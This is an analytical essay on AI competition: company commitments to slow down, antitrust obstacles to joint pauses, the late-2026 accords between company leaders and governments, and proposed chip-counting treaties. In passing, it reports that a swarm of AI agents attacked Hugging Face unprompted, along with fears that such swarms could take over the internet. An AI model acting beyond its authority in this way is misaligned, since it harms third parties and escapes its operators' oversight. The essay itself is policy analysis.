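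In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would remove a competitor at the most dangerous moment, but OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and a company that is behind has a strong motive to find fault with the leader's values. The promise also has no effect while OpenAI believes that it is ahead.

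Some clauses in companies' safety frameworks instead let a company weaken its protections when a rival fails to take similar precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed something similar if Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act. Companies revise these documents often, so the clauses may have changed.

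These clauses allow small risks to accumulate. The argument for them is that one more unprotected model adds little danger once a comparable one is available, but several companies may each add a little. If a reckless release creates a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and three other companies respond by lowering their own safeguards, each adding 1 percentage point, the total risk rises to 8 percent.

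### Permission to coordinate

Companies that agree to pause AI development may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn agreements to limit output, whatever the justification. They might treat a joint pause this way because it is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and selling products.

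Safety may not be a good enough defense even if a court agrees to weigh the benefits. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. A court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a global catastrophe, but a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. State attorneys general can also sue when the federal government chooses not to.

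The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is little antitrust risk. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another's work. But the features that make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

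Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver that would let rivals discuss safety, but this would not be enough for companies that also operate in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability standards.

American regulators could issue guidance on which safety agreements they would tolerate, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would also replace easily broken promises with a rule for all developers.

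### Joint projects and mergers

Two companies that merge no longer need to race each other. The overview also suggests public control, which goes further than a merger. Countries could develop advanced AI together, as they study particle physics at CERN in Switzerland.

The formal models give only limited support for reducing the number of competitors. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from five teams to two can cut the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 percent, but under other assumptions two teams are more dangerous than five. A merger combines staff and computers, so the merged company may move faster in its race with the remaining rivals. Antitrust authorities would also have to approve it, since American law forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

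### What company leaders promised in September 2026

By late summer 2026, several people inside the leading companies were saying publicly that the race was going too fast. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that two days later the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving because his company and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

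In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up its own development, he argued, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He did not propose to halt training, but thought that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

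The heads of three rival companies responded within hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports.

| Leader | Position on slowing down | Specific commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed it | Give outside evaluators employee-like access, whatever rivals do |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that companies need to "pace the frontier" | Match the evaluator commitment; not go public in 2026 |
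| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Wrote "Dario is right" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work | None |

None of them promised to slow model training by any particular amount. Amodei's plan had two further steps, common limits among companies in democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments, and both depended on other people. He also said democracies could slow down by no more than American companies' lead over China's, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

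In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He adds that AI stocks fell that week, giving companies another reason not to act on their warnings.

Other critics doubted the leaders' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid to shape regulation in their favor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial incentives make the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted in a newsletter about the article that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared his evaluators to supervisors who work inside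 banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

### What followed by December

On September 29 President Trump and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, the arrangement Karpf had warned against.

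METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic on November 5. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found that models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Competition therefore limited what rivals and the public could check, though METR itself had seen the evidence.

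Anthropic took further steps alone. It delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, and Amodei said the time had helped it fix more than 18,000 security issues. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests that the shorter wait slows development very little. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster, researchers who use the old one for 14 more days end up only about two days behind. After a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would be 10 to 15 days behind. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would put them a week behind. The delay to training was probably a larger sacrifice than the wait. Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic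 may lengthen the wait. The wait also leaves time for testing.

Amodei thinks such steps can spread through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, safety brings a competitive advantage. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages its rivals to race as well as to adopt responsible practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and says that without laws, a single company that refuses to cooperate could endanger the public.

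By December, companies had accepted some outside inspection and some delay without a law requiring it, but nobody had agreed to a common limit on speed, the measure that would change the race most.

### Power, incumbents and lost time

Large companies can often afford to comply with rules that small ones cannot. A rule that costs $20 million a year to meet takes 4 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 0.04 percent for one that earns $50 billion. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Amodei's proposals to letting makers of new drugs design an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market.

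Exemptions can reduce this problem. California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei told critics that the company tries to favor rules that slow leading developers and help smaller ones, according to Fortune (2026). But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A new company with rich investors and no customers could train a very powerful model, so an exemption based on spending or on a model's abilities would exempt fewer dangerous developers.

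Concentrated power is harder to avoid. A merged company or a single public project would have fewer competitors to expose its mistakes or offer people an alternative. A government that can block models could also use that power against a company it dislikes, so Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions. Rules that delay public releases but allow internal use could mean that only a handful of companies can use the strongest AI.

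Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented, but he still thinks that delay is worth accepting to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

### Choosing measures if competition is only an amplifier

Most of the case for these measures doesn't depend on whether competition can cause a catastrophe by itself. In the invented example of an overview that includes misuse and rogue AI, ending the race removed 10.2 percentage points of risk, and it would still have removed 8.5 if there were no residual race risk. Common tests, liability, outside evaluators and permission to coordinate on safety would still be worth considering, because they make companies less likely to release a model that terrorists can misuse or that nobody can control.

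If competition only amplifies other risks, though, the comparison with other measures would change. Good enough security and alignment would make even a fierce race fairly safe, and a government could ask whether they cost less than slowing it. Mergers would need stronger evidence because they concentrate power the most, and outright bans because they cause the longest delay. The tax on automated jobs would lose its main justification as protection against catastrophe. It is meant for an economy in which every machine works properly and obeys its owner, so if the race posed no remaining risk there, the tax would have to be defended as ordinary economic policy.

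## Choosing measures against competition between states

A legislature can make every company in its country follow the same safety rules, but none has authority over both the United States and China. States that want a common rule have to agree on it and enforce it against one another. They have pursued two aims. The first is to keep people in charge of the use of force, which would make a flash war less likely. The second is to slow or share the development of advanced AI, which would reduce most of the dangers that a race makes worse. Two countries could achieve the first aim without the second if they kept people in control of their missiles but still raced to build superintelligence.

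### Human control of weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement had no legal force and did not provide for inspections. It also covered only the final decision, so a president who ordered a launch because AI had detected, assessed and summarized an attack would still be complying with it.

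In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that set up consultations on autonomous weapons. A year later, the United States joined Russia in voting against the next resolution on the subject, which still passed easily. The Assembly also passed a resolution in 2025 on AI in the systems that command and control nuclear weapons, with the United States and Russia again among the opponents. These resolutions show what most governments want, but they are recommendations, and even the states that vote for them have no duty to follow them.

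A treaty would bind the states that joined it. The usual place to negotiate one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states backed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block an instrument. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain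 or whether it will be binding.

China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons that nobody can switch off once they start. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would leave most autonomous drones legal.

The leaders of China and the United States met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human being involved, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep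 AI under human control.

| Text or statement | What it asks of states | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| UN resolutions, 2024 and 2025 | Talks on autonomous weapons; human control in nuclear command | Recommendation |
| Geneva conference, November 2026 | Further work on an undefined instrument | Commits members to more talks |
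| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | A human involved in major military operations | Political promise, as an American official described it |

The word "major" could matter a great deal because, in the earlier example of a border incident that escalates through automatic replies, none of the first replies is a major operation. By the time a reply is major, the fighting may be too fast for anyone to stop.

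It would also be hard to check whether a country was keeping such a promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software setting may determine whether an officer has to approve a launch, and a government can change that setting after the inspectors leave. This makes the promise less effective at reducing competition, because a country that delegates out of fear of its rival's automation needs a reason to believe that the rival has not done the same. In the invented example of false alarms, most of the benefit of human review came only when both countries used it.

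Supporters of a ban could negotiate it outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get a stronger text, but without the strongest military powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could lose members for the same reason if it left out a dangerous neighbor.

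### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two countries agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a communication channel for AI incidents, and a plan for their militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House announced the same dialogue and channel but used "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, in place of "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

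The channel could be useful. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese bank instead, the Chinese government might have blamed the United States, and the US government could have called quickly to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But a channel mainly helps with accidents and misunderstandings. It does little to reduce competition, because each country still has as much reason to build powerful AI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that hotlines lose much of their value if AI leaves leaders less time to decide.

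Neither government has offered to slow down. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the September summit, although analysts valued the working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

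### A treaty that counts chips

Several researchers have drafted agreements that go much further. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Aaron Scher and three colleagues published it in November 2025. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Much of the draft concerns verification, because they assume the members won't trust one another.

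1. **Counting.** Members register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move the chips to declared sites. Monitors at chip factories keep track of new ones.
2. **Limits.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Smaller runs, down to 10²², are legal but monitored.
3. **Inspection.** A technical body that the coalition sets up checks what the registered chips are doing.
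4. **Searching.** Members use their intelligence services, reports from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice to look for undeclared chips.
5. **Response.** A breach can lead to sanctions and, if those fail, to sabotage or military force.

Some arithmetic shows why the first limit is so low. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 percent of that. An unregistered cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations. The danger comes from larger hidden stocks. To train a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times the limit, a country would need about eight years with 1,000 hidden chips, or 29 days with 100,000.

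If the world has ten million such chips, 100,000 is only 1 percent, so the count has to be quite accurate. Hiding that many in one place would be difficult, since they would use as much power as 100,000 American homes. A government could instead spread them over a hundred sites that each used about as much electricity as a hospital. Training would then be slower, because the sites would have to exchange data over long distances, but it might still take only months.

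Better training methods would gradually undermine the count. If researchers cut the calculations needed to train the same model by two-thirds each year, then after four years the country with 1,000 hidden chips could train it in 36 days instead of eight years. The draft therefore also bans some research. This is its weakest part, because a new training method can fit on a laptop and is harder to detect than a data center, which needs a power line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that more efficient methods would make monitoring harder, though they think the most advanced AI may continue to need large, visible clusters.

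Inspectors who can see what a computing cluster is doing may also learn how a rival builds its models, so verifying a treaty requires ways to confirm that a country is obeying the limit without revealing much else. Penalties would also have to be severe, possibly even for small breaches, and few concrete proposals exist. Economic sanctions are the usual starting point. Scher and colleagues include force as a last resort, which brings back the danger of a war fought to stop a rival's AI. Under a treaty, every government would at least know beforehand what would provoke an attack, but a mistaken report of a hidden data center could still start a war.

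### A joint laboratory

States could also build advanced AI together instead of stopping its development. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organization in the world allowed to build advanced AI. If all its members shared the benefits, none would gain by building it first.

The exclusive right is essential because a joint laboratory that works beside national ones, as CERN works beside university physics departments, would be one more competitor. An exclusive laboratory needs the same counting and inspection as a ban, and its members would also have to agree on who controls the result.

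The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed the dangerous parts of the industry worldwide. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. A country with a lead in AI might likewise want to keep it until inspections had begun, while its rivals refused inspections that would preserve the lead.

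Less ambitious cooperation is easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that rivals could work together on safety techniques, ways to prevent severe misuse, and verification tools. This could make a race less dangerous without slowing it, and the verification tools might later make a treaty possible.

### The case for racing

The best argument against all these agreements is that a rival may not keep them. If China won't stop, American restraint only changes who builds superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He warns of the power that superintelligence would give an authoritarian state, and also argues that a comfortable lead lets a country be cautious, because it can spend part of a two-year lead on alignment but has no time to spare with a lead of two months.

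The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is 1, widening the lead from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 90 to 50 percent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but report other arguments from its supporters. AI that cures diseases does more good if it arrives sooner. Alignment researchers may need advanced models, both to study and to help with their research, so slowing AI could also slow safety research. And if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a small lead might become a large one.

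### The case against it

*Against racing to AGI* grants most of these assumptions at first and argues that racing is still a mistake, even for the likely winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps. First, they lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers. Second, they lower the value of racing alone, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Third, they raise the value of mutual restraint, because cooperation has its own benefits. The last column below shows the lowest probability a state can assign to its rival holding back and still expect to do better by holding back itself.

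| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Restraint is better if the rival's chance of restraint is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never better |
| Add the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never better |
| Doubt the advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never better; equal at 100% |
| Add gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

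Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, and that order shows where their argument is vulnerable. After the first two revisions, racing is still at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does. The conclusion therefore depends on the third revision, which turns on whether states can verify and enforce an agreement. Someone who thinks states can't do this could accept every danger the paper describes and still want to race.

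A leader who fears extinction more than defeat might disagree. If the payoff for a mutual race in the third row is −1 instead of 1, restraint is at least as good as racing whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility and set it aside. The argument for restraint is limited because a rival that races alone could also cause extinction, so the payoff for holding back alone would have to fall too.

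If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are also of little use to a country that can't risk stopping. And some protections depend on laws, diplomacy and public debate, which better AI may not speed up much.

The promise to use a lead for caution has already been partly tested. American companies have been ahead of Chinese ones for years, but by December 2026 the clearest pause was Anthropic's two-month delay in training one model. Supporters of racing could answer that the lead is still too small to use this way. But Katzke and Futerman object that a rival that sees the lead growing has more reason to attack, steal or hurry.

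### Whether China is racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and they cite a 2025 study in which the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither China's public statements nor its known investments showed that it was racing to AGI.

Chinese views from 2026 are mixed. After the May summit, the AI governance center at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. But Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected tighter American controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

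China has also taken some steps on safety. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that a government framework published in September added loss of control to its list of risks, and that officials plan a law covering AI's whole life cycle. Tencent became the first major Chinese AI company to publish outside evaluations of its new model's most serious risks. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, said that self-improving AI would require international cooperation. Such openness was rare until recently. One analysis found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026.

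This is evidence that China's government and companies worry about some of the same dangers as American ones, and it weakens the claim that a rival will never cooperate. But a company can publish safety reports while racing, as the leading American companies do, and China has not said what limits on development it would accept. Nobody can know whether China would stop racing until the United States makes an offer that China could verify.

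### Who would be responsible for a treaty

Suppose a government divides its work according to an overview of AI risks. The health and interior ministries handle misuse, and a standards agency handles rogue AI. If the overview has a race category, the foreign ministry probably takes it on, and treaties become its main task. Without that category, each of the other bodies may conclude that treaties are someone else's job. The health ministry can ask laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA, and the standards agency can test models, but neither can negotiate with China over chips.

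The loss could be large. In the earlier hypothetical overview, an agreement that halved the race's effect reduced risk by 5 percentage points, mostly from misuse and rogue AI. The bodies responsible for those two risks would therefore have had good reason to want the agreement.

A separate category isn't the only solution, though. The Biological Weapons Convention deals with a form of misuse, and Scher and colleagues wrote their draft mainly out of fear of misaligned AI. The American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for "incidents", and Bessent insisted that human control of military operations had nothing to do with competition. A government that records competition in a column can also put one office in charge of that column, but it has to remember to do so, because a column is less obviously a task to assign than a heading is.

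### Whether the word "race" makes the race worse

Describing AI development as a race could also encourage one. Officials who read that their country is in a race may conclude that they should win it, and foreign officials who read the same document may conclude the same about their own country. In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that race rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing, because it can discourage careful development and cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise fear a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which one state's decision to race persuades the other that it must race too.

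In their final table, language could matter most where a state should hold back if it sees a 40 percent chance that its rival will show restraint, but race if it sees a 30 percent chance. A few speeches about winning might be enough to lower its estimate that far. Under the payoffs in the first row, words would make no difference because the state would race anyway.

The United States has raced on a false belief before. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviets had very few. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviets built up their own force over the following decade. That buildup had several causes, including the Soviet retreat in the Cuban Missile Crisis, so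 it is unclear from this case how much American talk of a gap contributed.

A government that avoids discussing the AI race can't propose a limit on it. An overview can reduce the danger of encouraging the race by describing what each country has done and how certain the evidence is. A negotiator can use a statement like "China has announced a law covering AI's whole life cycle but has not offered to limit training", whereas "China is racing to AGI" mainly gives other countries a reason to race.
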